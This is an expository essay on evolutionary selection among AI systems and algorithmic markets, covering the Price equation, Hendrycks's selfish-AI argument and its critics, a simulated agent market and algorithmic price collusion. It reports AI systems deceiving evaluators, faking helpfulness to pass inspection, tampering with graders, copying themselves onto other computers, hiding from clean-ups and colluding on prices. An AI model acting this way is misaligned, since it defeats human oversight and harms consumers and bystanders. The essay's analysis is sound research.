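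A short piece of algebra describes what selection does to any trait, whether or not the trait is what makes a type successful. Fitness here means the rate at which a type gains users, copies or resources relative to others. Let type $i$ have share $x_i$ of the population, fitness $f_i$ and trait value $z_i$, and write $\bar f$ and $\bar z$ for the population averages. After one round of selection, type $i$ has a share of $x_if_i/\bar f$. If its copies have an average trait value of $z_i'$, which may differ from $z_i$, the new population average is

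$$\bar z'=\sum_i x_i\frac{f_i}{\bar f}\,z_i'.$$

Subtracting the old average $\bar z=\sum_i x_iz_i$, and splitting the result into the part that comes from changed shares and the part that comes from changed traits, gives

$$\bar z'-\bar z=\sum_i x_i\left(\frac{f_i}{\bar f}-1\right)z_i+\sum_i x_i\frac{f_i}{\bar f}\,(z_i'-z_i).$$

Relative fitness $f_i/\bar f$ always averages 1, so the first sum is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. This is the Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price:

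$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\,z\right)+\text{transmission}.$$

The transmission term is the average change between a type and its copies, with successful types counting for more.

Take two types of AI system with equal shares. The first has fitness 1.0 and gives people a benefit of 10, and the second has fitness 1.2 and gives a benefit of 6. Average fitness is 1.1, so their relative fitnesses are about 0.909 and 1.091, and the covariance is

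$$\tfrac12(-0.091)(10-8)+\tfrac12(0.091)(6-8)\approx-0.18.$$

If copies are exact, the average benefit falls from 8 to 7.82 in one round. After ten rounds the second type has grown by a factor of $1.2^{10}\approx6.19$ relative to the first and holds 86% of the market, and the average benefit is about 6.56. Neither type has changed, so someone who tested each system every round would record benefits of 10 and 6 every time.

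Average fitness rises while average benefit falls. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the Price equation and then uses fitness itself as the trait. With exact copying, the change in average fitness equals the variance of fitness divided by its mean, so it is never negative. In the example, average fitness rises from 1.1 to about 1.109 in the first round. This result, Fisher's fundamental theorem, guarantees an increase in whatever makes types spread, which is not necessarily progress.

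The example shows only that average benefit falls, and total benefit can still rise. If there are 50 systems of each type, and the faster-growing ones find new customers instead of taking the other type's, total benefit rises from 800 to about 2,358 over the ten rounds. It falls only if the market is roughly fixed in size. The example also sets transmission to zero. If developers improved every system's benefit by 0.2 each round, that would outweigh selection in every round, because the covariance is never below −0.183. Developers influence later versions through the transmission term, so assuming that a designer sets the objective amounts to assuming that this term dominates.

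A trait can covary with fitness even if buyers don't dislike it, as long as it accompanies another trait that affects fitness. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) reports that when AI agents were charged only for the text they produced, their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although wrong answers cost them no more than right ones.

### Does the market select values?

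The most precise results about survival concern investors. Traders who are right about the future should gain at the expense of those who are wrong, until prices reflect the beliefs of those who remain. Blume and Easley called this the market selection hypothesis.

Suppose it rains on 60% of days, and every day traders can buy one asset that pays if it rains and another that pays if it stays dry. Ann believes the chance of rain is 60% and Bob believes it is 50%. Both save the same fraction of their wealth and split it between the two assets according to their beliefs, which is the best policy for someone with logarithmic utility. On a wet day Ann's wealth relative to Bob's is multiplied by $0.6/0.5=1.2$, and on a dry day by $0.4/0.5=0.8$. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

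$$0.6\ln1.2+0.4\ln0.8\approx0.020$$

a day. After 100 days Ann's relative wealth will typically have grown more than sevenfold, and in the long run she will own almost everything.

The figure of 0.020 is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to Bob's beliefs, a measure of how wrong he is. Ann's is zero. More generally, Blume and Easley give trader $i$ a survival index

$$s_i=\log\beta_i-I_i,$$

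where $I_i$ is this measure of error and $\beta_i$ is the discount factor, which is closer to 1 for more patient people. A trader whose index is lower than somebody else's eventually loses everything. If Bob's discount factor is 0.98 and Ann's is 0.95, his index is about −0.040 and hers is −0.051. Bob wins, and prices settle at his mistaken 50%.

The index does not include attitude to risk, though it mattered in earlier work. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, starts from a 1992 result by Blume and Easley that, among traders who all follow the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcomes end up with all the wealth. If nobody does this, a trader with accurate beliefs can lose to one with inaccurate beliefs, because a poor choice of risks can cost more than a poor forecast.

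The later results let traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy. Sandroni showed that if traders are equally patient and at least one has accurate expectations, only traders with accurate expectations survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to every Pareto-optimal allocation in an economy whose total resources stay within fixed bounds. This covers competitive equilibrium when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. Traders then sell claims on events they consider unlikely and buy claims on events they expect, so those who are right hold the claims that pay out. In an economy that grows without limit, traders' attitudes to risk can again affect who survives.

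The result can also fail when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley construct an example with a single asset that doubles the money invested in it. One trader knows this, another thinks it triples, and the two are otherwise alike. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return, so the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to under 2% in ten periods. She would like to bet against him, but no asset lets her. If one did, his share would shrink toward zero instead.

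Even in the complete-market result, Ann's survival depends only on her patience and her beliefs, not on most of what people mean by values. She can spend what she takes out of the market on yachts or on hospitals, and her survival will be the same. This gives some support to Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, since people with ordinary human purposes would not lose wealth to a misaligned AI merely because it has different ones.

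That neutrality ends when a value changes how its holder competes. A payment firm's finances are unaffected if its owners give half their dividends to fraud victims, but they are worse if the firm keeps a fraud safeguard after its rival has dropped one. Blume and Easley compare trading rules to phenotypes, the traits an organism displays, because preferences affect survival only through the behaviour they produce. Two AI systems with different goals but identical market behaviour will therefore do equally well, so we can't tell from their success which one is aligned.

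### When selection is weak

Selection can be so slow that it hardly matters. A type that starts with 1% of a market and grows 20% faster than its rival each round needs about 50 rounds to reach 99%, or about four years if a round is a month. If it grows only 1% faster, it needs more than 900 rounds, or about 77 years. In slow markets, such as housing in the small city of Ithaca, New York, Blume and Easley expect people to learn from one another faster than trade can redistribute wealth. Behaviour may then spread because people talk about it, even if it earns them nothing extra.

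Some firms are also protected from selection. The economist Stephen Enke, another early supporter of the selection argument, restricted it in 1951 to firms in active competition and excluded isolated monopolies. Friedman's wording allowed a failing business to survive on outside resources, which describes any company whose investors cover its losses for years. Similar protection exists inside firms. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) notes that profits and losses reach the firm, while individual rewards depend on the firm's accounting and incentives. A product that loses money or does harm can last a long time inside a company that is profitable overall.

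Copying errors weaken selection by changing which types spread. When errors are common, a very successful type may have mostly unsuccessful copies, so a less successful type whose copies all do fairly well can overtake it. Harris describes this effect, called survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. Errors can also help. Alchian points out that a firm that imitates a rival badly may discover something better by accident.

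When conditions change quickly, the surviving firms are the ones that suited the earlier market. If the covariance between fitness and benefit is negative in one round and positive in the next, the average benefit may show no lasting change. A firm that does better after trying something new also can't tell whether the change helped or the market improved. Even when nothing else changes, trial and error can miss the best option. Alchian compares it to a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock and never find the top of the heap.

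Selection for quality also weakens when buyers can't verify it. Few people can tell whether an AI system's tax advice is good when they get it. If a better system and a worse one look the same to customers, the difference in quality has no direct effect on fitness. Selection for other traits continues, and confident wording or a lower price may win customers more reliably than correct advice. In Harris's model, if deceiving human evaluators increases a system's fitness in addition to real capability, selection favours both deception and capability.

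### Profit and welfare

The usual defence of markets amounts to a claim that fitness and benefit covary positively. If customers can judge what they buy and nobody else bears the costs, a product that does more for them will attract more of them. Swapping the two fitness values in the earlier example gives this case, and the average benefit rises from 8 to 8.18 in one round and to about 9.44 after ten. Stronger competition, meaning larger differences in growth between better and worse performers, moves the average faster in either direction, so it helps people when profit comes from serving them and does harm when profit comes from misleading them or from costs that fall on others.

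Selection can also hurt the people it acts on, even when it makes the market more accurate. If Ann and Bob are equally patient, Ann's victory moves prices towards the true chance of rain and leaves Bob with nothing. Both entered every trade willingly because each expected to gain, but they could not both have been right. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank market arrangements when people's beliefs differ, and uses it to examine restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs. A limit on how much Bob can bet would let him keep some of his money, but his mistake would also affect the price for longer.

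## Does selection among AI systems favour harmful ones?

Selection spreads any trait that accompanies growth, whether helpful or harmful. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, expects selection among AI systems to favour mostly harmful traits. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens developers' control over which systems succeed, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers may still build altruistic systems, but the selfish ones will outcompete them.

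### From variation to selfishness

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all of them. The systems will differ, because armies, companies and private users want different things. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers modify existing models and reuse their data and training methods. Some types will spread faster than others. The Price equation requires only that new versions resemble old ones, so AI systems don't have to reproduce as animals do.

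These conditions are easy to meet, and they don't determine whether the result is good. In Hendrycks's own example, people switched to Chrome because Internet Explorer had become slow, insecure and incompatible with many websites. Selection served users well there. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim about selfishness.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases the spread of an organism's or system's own information, often at the expense of others. Behaviour can be selfish in this sense without bad intentions, as when a lion kills another male's cubs and so fathers more of its own. By this definition, an AI that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also includes an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs, because this reduces human control.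 The definition is so broad that some selfish behaviour may leave most people better off, as labour-saving machines often have. Showing that selection favours selfishness in this sense is therefore only part of showing that it favours harm.

The argument is more specific about moral constraints. Suppose two equally skilled AI agents follow different rules, one "never break the law" and the other "don't get caught breaking the law". The less scrupulous agent can do everything its rival can, and sometimes more. If $A$ is the set of actions open to the law-abiding agent and $B$ is the larger set open to the other, then for any profit function $u$

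$$\max_{b\in B}u(b)\ \ge\ \max_{a\in A}u(a).$$

This holds as long as profit depends only on the action taken. It can fail if customers, insurers or courts know which rule an agent follows and treat the agent accordingly. For example, a bank might pay more for an agent that is unable to launder money, and having fewer possible actions would then be more profitable.

Other traits could spread in a similar way. An AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. A company will probably keep a system that is entangled in its daily operations for longer than one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could be extremely short, so changes that take biological evolution thousands of years might take AI systems months.

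Evolution has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that it would extend to people. Animals help those who can return the favour, but AIs far more capable than us would gain little from our help, just as we gain little from cooperating with ravens. Animals also help their relatives, but we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Competition between groups could favour AIs that cooperate with one another and exclude us. Highly intelligent systems might discover moral truths, but that would protect people only if such truths exist, are good for people and guide what the systems do. The argument about returning favours applies only once AIs no longer need our help, and they still do.

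Hendrycks cites historical evidence that successful AI systems have become harder to understand. Engineers could inspect the rules of IBM's chess program Deep Blue, while the later program AlphaZero taught itself and was a far more versatile player. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence that they will accept systems that work against them.

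### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet these conditions, because they vary, inherit traits, and differ in how many puppies they have. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because for generations people have killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding.

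According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". The first, Lewontin's minimal definition, covers AI development, but it also covers every breeding programme. The second is blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, and this is the kind that produces the selfishness found in nature. An animal population usually counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and animals that escape this control go feral. AI systems are domesticated by that test, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild.

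AI development also differs from typical natural selection in how traits are passed on. Developers borrow from competitors and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, so lines of descent become unclear. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens selection. But borrowing can spread harmful traits faster than inheritance would. Hendrycks gives the example of companies that copied TikTok's addictive short videos.

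Competition may prevent the breeders from choosing what they want, which is a harder objection to the domestication reply. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, two other dangerous technologies. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

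Both industries were strictly regulated, so neither shows the effect of competition alone. Airline passengers also have an unusually good reason to choose carefully, since they may die in a crash and crashes make the news. The payment firms' customers have no such reason when dropping a safeguard hurts only people who use neither service.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army that keeps the deadliest of its AI weapons is breeding them in the same sense. They also agree that AI systems reproducing and competing without human control would be very dangerous. Their argument gives reason to doubt that AI systems will serve themselves, but much less reason to doubt that they will serve their owners at other people's expense.

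### How many breeders, and what can they see?

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In Tierra, an older computer simulation of an ecosystem, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved without anyone designing them.

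Müller and his co-authors think that AI development is gradually moving towards such ecosystems. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that the Darwin Gödel Machine is still a breeding programme, because an agent's success depends mostly on coding tests that people chose.

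Users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions of an open-weight model spread. Müller and his co-authors say this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders created today's dogs and crops, and that their different tastes make one dangerous type less likely to take over. That is a good answer if the breeders want different things, but in a market, firms with very different products all need revenue, so a trait that raises revenue can spread through all of them.

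Animal breeders usually select for traits such as coat colour or milk yield, which don't affect their ability to control the animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and Müller and his co-authors worry that this will close the gap in ability that lets humans stay in control. Boudry points out that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess programs only choose moves on a board, whereas an agent with access to money and computer systems has many more ways to cause harm, even if it has no desire to escape.

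The two sides disagree less about what users may select for. A developer might select for obedience, but a platform may then favour the versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour those that evade filters. Boudry accepts this and compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes. The harm in such cases comes from human purposes such as profit, so he does not count it as blind evolution. That distinction matters more for predicting whether AI systems will pursue their own survival than it does to the people harmed.

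In July 2026 the journal printed a shorter version of Boudry's critique along with a response. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even careful breeding can go wrong, because testers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails badly once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 independent tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing the failure. At ten million uses a day, the system would fail this way about 100 times a day.

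In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also selected by outward behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This shows the method can work, but a breeder's mistake affects one litter at a time, whereas a defect in a widely used model is present in every copy at once.

Boudry and Harris also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that apparent deception in language models imitates human writing and doesn't serve any interest of the model's own. He adds that it makes a model less successful, because developers retrain models that show it. But retraining penalises only the deception that developers notice, and selection in Harris's model favours systems that deceive their evaluators successfully.

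As evidence that the danger is close, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and made unauthorised copies of themselves there. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution. The experiments show that self-copying is within reach, but a feral population would also need copies that differ, pass on their differences and keep obtaining computing power for many generations.

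Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but expects that some will eventually get loose, by accident or through malice. Both sides think they would be hard to eradicate, because imperfect control selects for whatever evades it. Suppose 1% of the copies can hide, and a clean-up removes half of these and 99% of the rest. The hidden type then makes up about 34% of the survivors. If both types regrow equally fast, a second clean-up raises its share to 96%. Boudry nevertheless expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, that neither side wins permanently. He relies on well-behaved AI systems to hunt the feral ones, so his forecast depends on the well-behaved ones remaining competitive.

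### Twenty agents and two payment rules

The debate contrasts breeders, who choose traits, with blind selection, in which nobody chooses them. Many markets fall between the two, because people set prices without choosing all the traits those prices will favour. Pilgrim and colleagues built a small market of this kind to see which traits would spread.

Each run had 20 agents based on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. Each round, all 20 got the same arithmetic problem, such as subtracting one product of five-digit numbers from another. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 for each token (a word or part of a word)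 they produced.

An agent whose balance fell below zero disappeared. Its replacement received a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The same model rewrote the prompt, with instructions only to vary it. The agents knew nothing about the payment rules, remembered nothing from earlier rounds and got no feedback, so they couldn't adapt deliberately. A third condition had no payments. In each round, two randomly chosen agents disappeared, and their replacements received rewritten versions of randomly chosen prompts. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

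| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral, random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Each market selected for what it priced. Charging for tokens also destroyed accuracy, because agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was similar within each condition. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other. If an agent's relative fitness falls with its token use $t$ according to $f/\bar f=\alpha-\beta t$, then its covariance with accuracy $z$ is

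$$\mathrm{Cov}(f/\bar f,\,z)=-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(t,z).$$

Accuracy doesn't appear in the fitness function, but since $\mathrm{Cov}(t,z)$ is positive, selection reduces it anyway.

The surviving prompts in the market that fined errors told agents to work step by step and double-check their calculations, while those in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Selection was also more severe in the market that charged for tokens. In eight of its ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

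In the neutral condition, where prompts were rewritten without selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points. With only ten runs this was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the model tends to write more elaborate prompts. About half of the 57-point rise in the market that fined errors may therefore come from rewriting rather than selection, though final accuracy there was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition. Rewriting is less likely to explain the fall to 10%, since any such tendency would have raised accuracy.

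Pilgrim and colleagues built bankruptcy and copying into their experiment, so it can't show how strongly real markets select AI systems. The agents never traded or communicated, and the experiment used only one model. The buyers also paid full price for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten, whereas customers who check what they buy would soon leave.

The results give a rough estimate of how much checking buyers would need to do for accurate agents to have the advantage. At the end, the average agent in the market that fined errors used 283 more tokens and made 0.84 fewer errors per question than the average agent in the other market. If a market charged for tokens and also fined errors, the accurate type would do better only if the expected fine for an error exceeded $283/0.84\approx337$. With a fine of 500, buyers would need to check about two-thirds of the answers. Agents between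 these two types might do better than either, so the true figure could differ. Checking a multiplication is cheap, but checking legal or medical advice may cost as much as the advice itself.

The experiment poses problems for both sides of the debate. Nobody intended these agents to be wrong, so human control over the rules doesn't guarantee the traits people want. But a market with an equally simple rule, which fined errors, produced very accurate agents. The silent calculators took payment for useless answers, but they didn't resist replacement or seek influence, the traits that worry Hendrycks most.

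### Helping people as insurance

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who warn of an AI catastrophe to formally model their argument. Hendrycks's case is largely verbal, and it doesn't specify how much people would have to offer AI systems for cooperation to remain worthwhile. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives one answer, showing that selection can favour AI systems that help people even when helping slows their growth.

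The model concerns a lineage, a family of AI instances that share a policy and often the same weights and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on a service to people or uses all of them to make more copies. In a normal cycle, helping only reduces the resources left for copying. But with probability $p$, a shock such as a failure of the shared weights or power supply hits the whole lineage. People then restore each helpful instance with probability $s$ and each selfish one with probability $1-s$. Each instance that people restore adds $h_H$ copies, while the lineage's own ability to recover adds $h_A$ copies for every instance.

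Growth compounds, so the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth eventually dominates. If a share $f$ of a lineage's instances helps, that average is

$$I(f)=p\log\big[(1-s)h_H+h_A+f(2s-1)h_H\big]+(1-p)\log\big[m(1-fc)\big],$$

where $m$ is the number of copies that a selfish instance finances in a normal cycle. Suppose shocks occur in 2% of cycles, helping costs 10% of an instance's resources, people restore only helpful instances, and the lineage cannot recover by itself. A wholly selfish lineage grows fastest until the first shock destroys it. A lineage in which a fifth of the instances help gives up only 2% of its growth in a normal cycle, and that fifth survives. Helping people works like insurance.

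The share that maximises long-run growth is

$$f^*=\frac pc-(1-p)\frac{1-s}{2s-1}-(1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1},$$

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. The term $p/c$ is the value of the insurance. The next term subtracts what selfish instances receive from people by mistake, and the last subtracts what the lineage can do for itself. With $p=0.02$ and $c=0.10$, the formula gives these results.

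| Restoration accuracy $s$ | Lineage's own recovery relative to people's, $h_A/h_H$ | Share of instances that help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0% |

Selection favours any help only if $s$ exceeds about 0.855, even when a lineage depends completely on people. Even if people never make a mistake, help disappears once the lineage's own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what people provide, so AI systems can lose the incentive to help while they still partly depend on us.

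People can also reward helpful instances in normal cycles. If the reward is worth a fraction $B$ of normal growth and $(2s-1)B\ge c$, selection favours a lineage in which every instance helps. With 95% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of about 11% is enough. This resembles an ordinary sale, in which customers pay for a service worth more to them than it costs to provide. The insurance effect matters most for benefits that nobody pays for, such as the protection a safeguard gives bystanders.

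### How the incentive to help can disappear

A lineage may become less dependent on people by investing in its own recovery. Lo and Zhao find that selection switches abruptly from favouring help for people to favouring this investment once a unit of investment produces more than $(2s-1)h_H/c$ units of recovery capacity. With the figures above, 95% accuracy and $h_H=1$, the switch comes at 9 units. After the switch, the lineage still spends resources on insurance, but people no longer benefit from it.

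Dependence can also fall without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies and the AI population grows tenfold, each instance can expect a tenth as much help. If $h_A/h_H$ was 0.02, it rises to 0.2, and under perfect restoration the share of instances that help falls from 18% to less than 1%. This loss becomes permanent if the AI population can keep growing without people's help. Hendrycks's doubts about reciprocity are therefore reasonable, but they apply to a particular stage of development. Before that stage, AI cannot drive the human population to zero in the model if AI systems cannot recover at all by themselves and people's capacity to restore them shrinks with the human population.

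People may also stop being selective about which AI systems they restore. Telling helpful systems from harmful ones takes effort but benefits everyone, so each person would rather leave it to others. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who make this effort die out over generations if the benefits are shared equally. If they keep enough of the benefit, selective restoration can persist once enough people practise it. Change over human generations is far too slow to matter in today's AI industry, but firms face the same problem. A cloud provider that refuses to restart a profitable but harmful system loses the revenue, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

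This problem is more serious than the model suggests, because AI systems are restored by a developer or cloud company rather than by "people" as a group, and that company usually wants the most profitable systems back first. If these are also the most helpful ones, $s$ will be high, but if the profit comes from harming outsiders, restoration will reliably favour harmful systems.

Penalties for harmful systems can be too light or too severe. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, inspectors misclassify 10% of instances, and growth falls by 10% for systems that help honestly, 15% for those that fake it and 20% for those that escape control. Honest help does best only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a punished instance's copies. Below that range, selfish systems grow faster. Above it, faking does best, because fakers avoid a severe penalty that honest systems sometimes receive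 by mistake. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which many of about 1,200 agents worked on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that evading checks is a realistic option for AI agents, but it doesn't show that selection spreads this behaviour.

The model's results depend heavily on some of its assumptions. The insurance requires a mixture of helpful and selfish instances, so instances must choose independently. If all the copies in a lineage make the same choice in each cycle, selection generally favours either always helping or never helping. Copies of one model may well behave alike. Lo and Zhao also simply assume that helpful activity increases human population growth and selfish activity reduces it. They treat their thresholds as theoretical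 conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved.

### Where the disagreement can be tested

Hendrycks's conclusion can hold while AI systems remain under human control, but only if the people who choose them reward harmful traits. They might do so knowingly, because the harm falls on others, or unknowingly, because they can't tell what they are buying. The token experiment demonstrates that unintended selection can happen. Researchers could use sales data to estimate how common it is, for example by comparing products' sales with their results in independent tests of accuracy or safety. Hendrycks also claims that AI systems would seek power for themselves, which needs evidence that power-seeking helps a system spread even after developers and customers have reacted to it.

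Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on people keeping control of copying. The evidence so far supports this assumption, since companies still decide which models to train and release, and experiments in self-copying have not produced an evolving population. Extending their reassuring conclusion from AI systems' motives to society would also require buyers to notice harm and care about it when it falls on someone else. The histories of aviation and nuclear power support this only where regulation and liability make harm expensive.

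Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until it is measurable. They propose assessing whole deployments for their capacity to evolve, as well as testing models for dangerous abilities. Based on Lo and Zhao's model, these assessments might include how reliably the people who restart failed systems favour the helpful ones, and how much of that recovery the systems could manage alone.

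## What has gone wrong in markets run by algorithms and AI agents?

Software has set prices and traded shares for years, so some of the failures people predict for AI markets have had time to happen. The best field evidence comes from petrol prices and one stock-market crash, both involving algorithms much simpler than today's language models. Most of what we know about language-model agents in markets comes from simulations, in which researchers choose the products, customers and rules.

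### How algorithms learn to keep prices high

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can learn to do this by trial and error. In the paper's simulation, two firms sold similar products, and each firm's program chose among 15 prices every period. The competitive price was about 1.47 times the cost of a unit, and the monopoly price was about 1.9 times that cost.

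The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated long-run profit from charging price $a$ in situation $s$. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had $225\times15=3{,}375$ entries. After each period the program revised one of them:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

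Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, $\delta$ is the weight given to the next period's profit (0.95 in the main experiments), and $\alpha$ determines how quickly new experience replaces the old estimate. Both programs started by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time.

The $\delta$ term makes retaliation matter. A price cut raises $\pi$ immediately, but if the rival tends to respond with a low price, the cut leads to a situation $s'$ with low profits, and the estimate for cutting falls. Once both tables contain such estimates, each program does best by keeping its price high.

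Calvano and colleagues checked that this was happening by waiting until the prices had settled and then forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time and reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3–4% on average.

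They measured the result by the profit gain

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi^M$ the profit if the firms priced like a monopolist. The gain was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. It fell to 16% when $\delta$ was 0.35, so that future punishment counted for little, and up to 12 points of that could come from the coarse list of prices. Programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore could not punish, also gained little. The high prices thus depended on the threat of punishment.

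Researchers disagree about why the programs collude. Hadfield and Koh describe studies that attribute this to too little exploration, since a program that stops experimenting early may never discover that a more aggressive strategy is profitable. In one of these studies, forcing the programs to keep exploring moved prices back towards the competitive level.

### From simulations to petrol stations

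The obvious objection is that the programs took too long to learn. In a typical setting they needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. But when they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time, so training in advance helps but doesn't let newly paired programs collude at once.

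The simulated market was also very stable. When one firm entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60% and punishments became mild enough that price cuts were often profitable. Calvano and colleagues did not model cost changes that only one firm can see, which would make it hard for a rival to tell whether that firm cut its price to undercut others or because its costs had fallen.

Other learning methods may not collude at all. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard algorithms in a market where the products were identical and the cheaper seller took every customer. Of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm, 20 ended near the competitive price. When UCB played against itself, prices stayed close to the maximum. The seven did not include Q-learning, which Calvano and colleagues had found to collude even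 with identical products. A regulator who knows only that two rivals use learning algorithms therefore can't tell what prices to expect.

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to their profit margins. There was no published list of the stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt may also differ from those that don't, so they used adoption decisions made at brand headquarters, which influence whether a station adopts but don't depend on its local conditions.

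Margins rose only at stations that had competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted the software. In a 2020 working paper on the same market, Assad and colleagues found that margins in two-station markets rose 28% when both stations adopted it and didn't change when only one did. This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps a station understand its customers, because a station with no competitors should then gain too. The pattern doesn't show that the software punished price cuts, since margins could also rise if two programs failed to compete for some other reason. It is still the strongest evidence that the problem exists outside simulations.

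### Language models as price-setters

The objection about learning time applies much less to language models, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the Calvano set-up with language-model agents instructed in plain language to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. The result held when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent, and with the newer model GPT-5.2.

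Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected profits. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. Agents given the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars in their reasoning. To test whether the reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run. The agent then charged substantially more.

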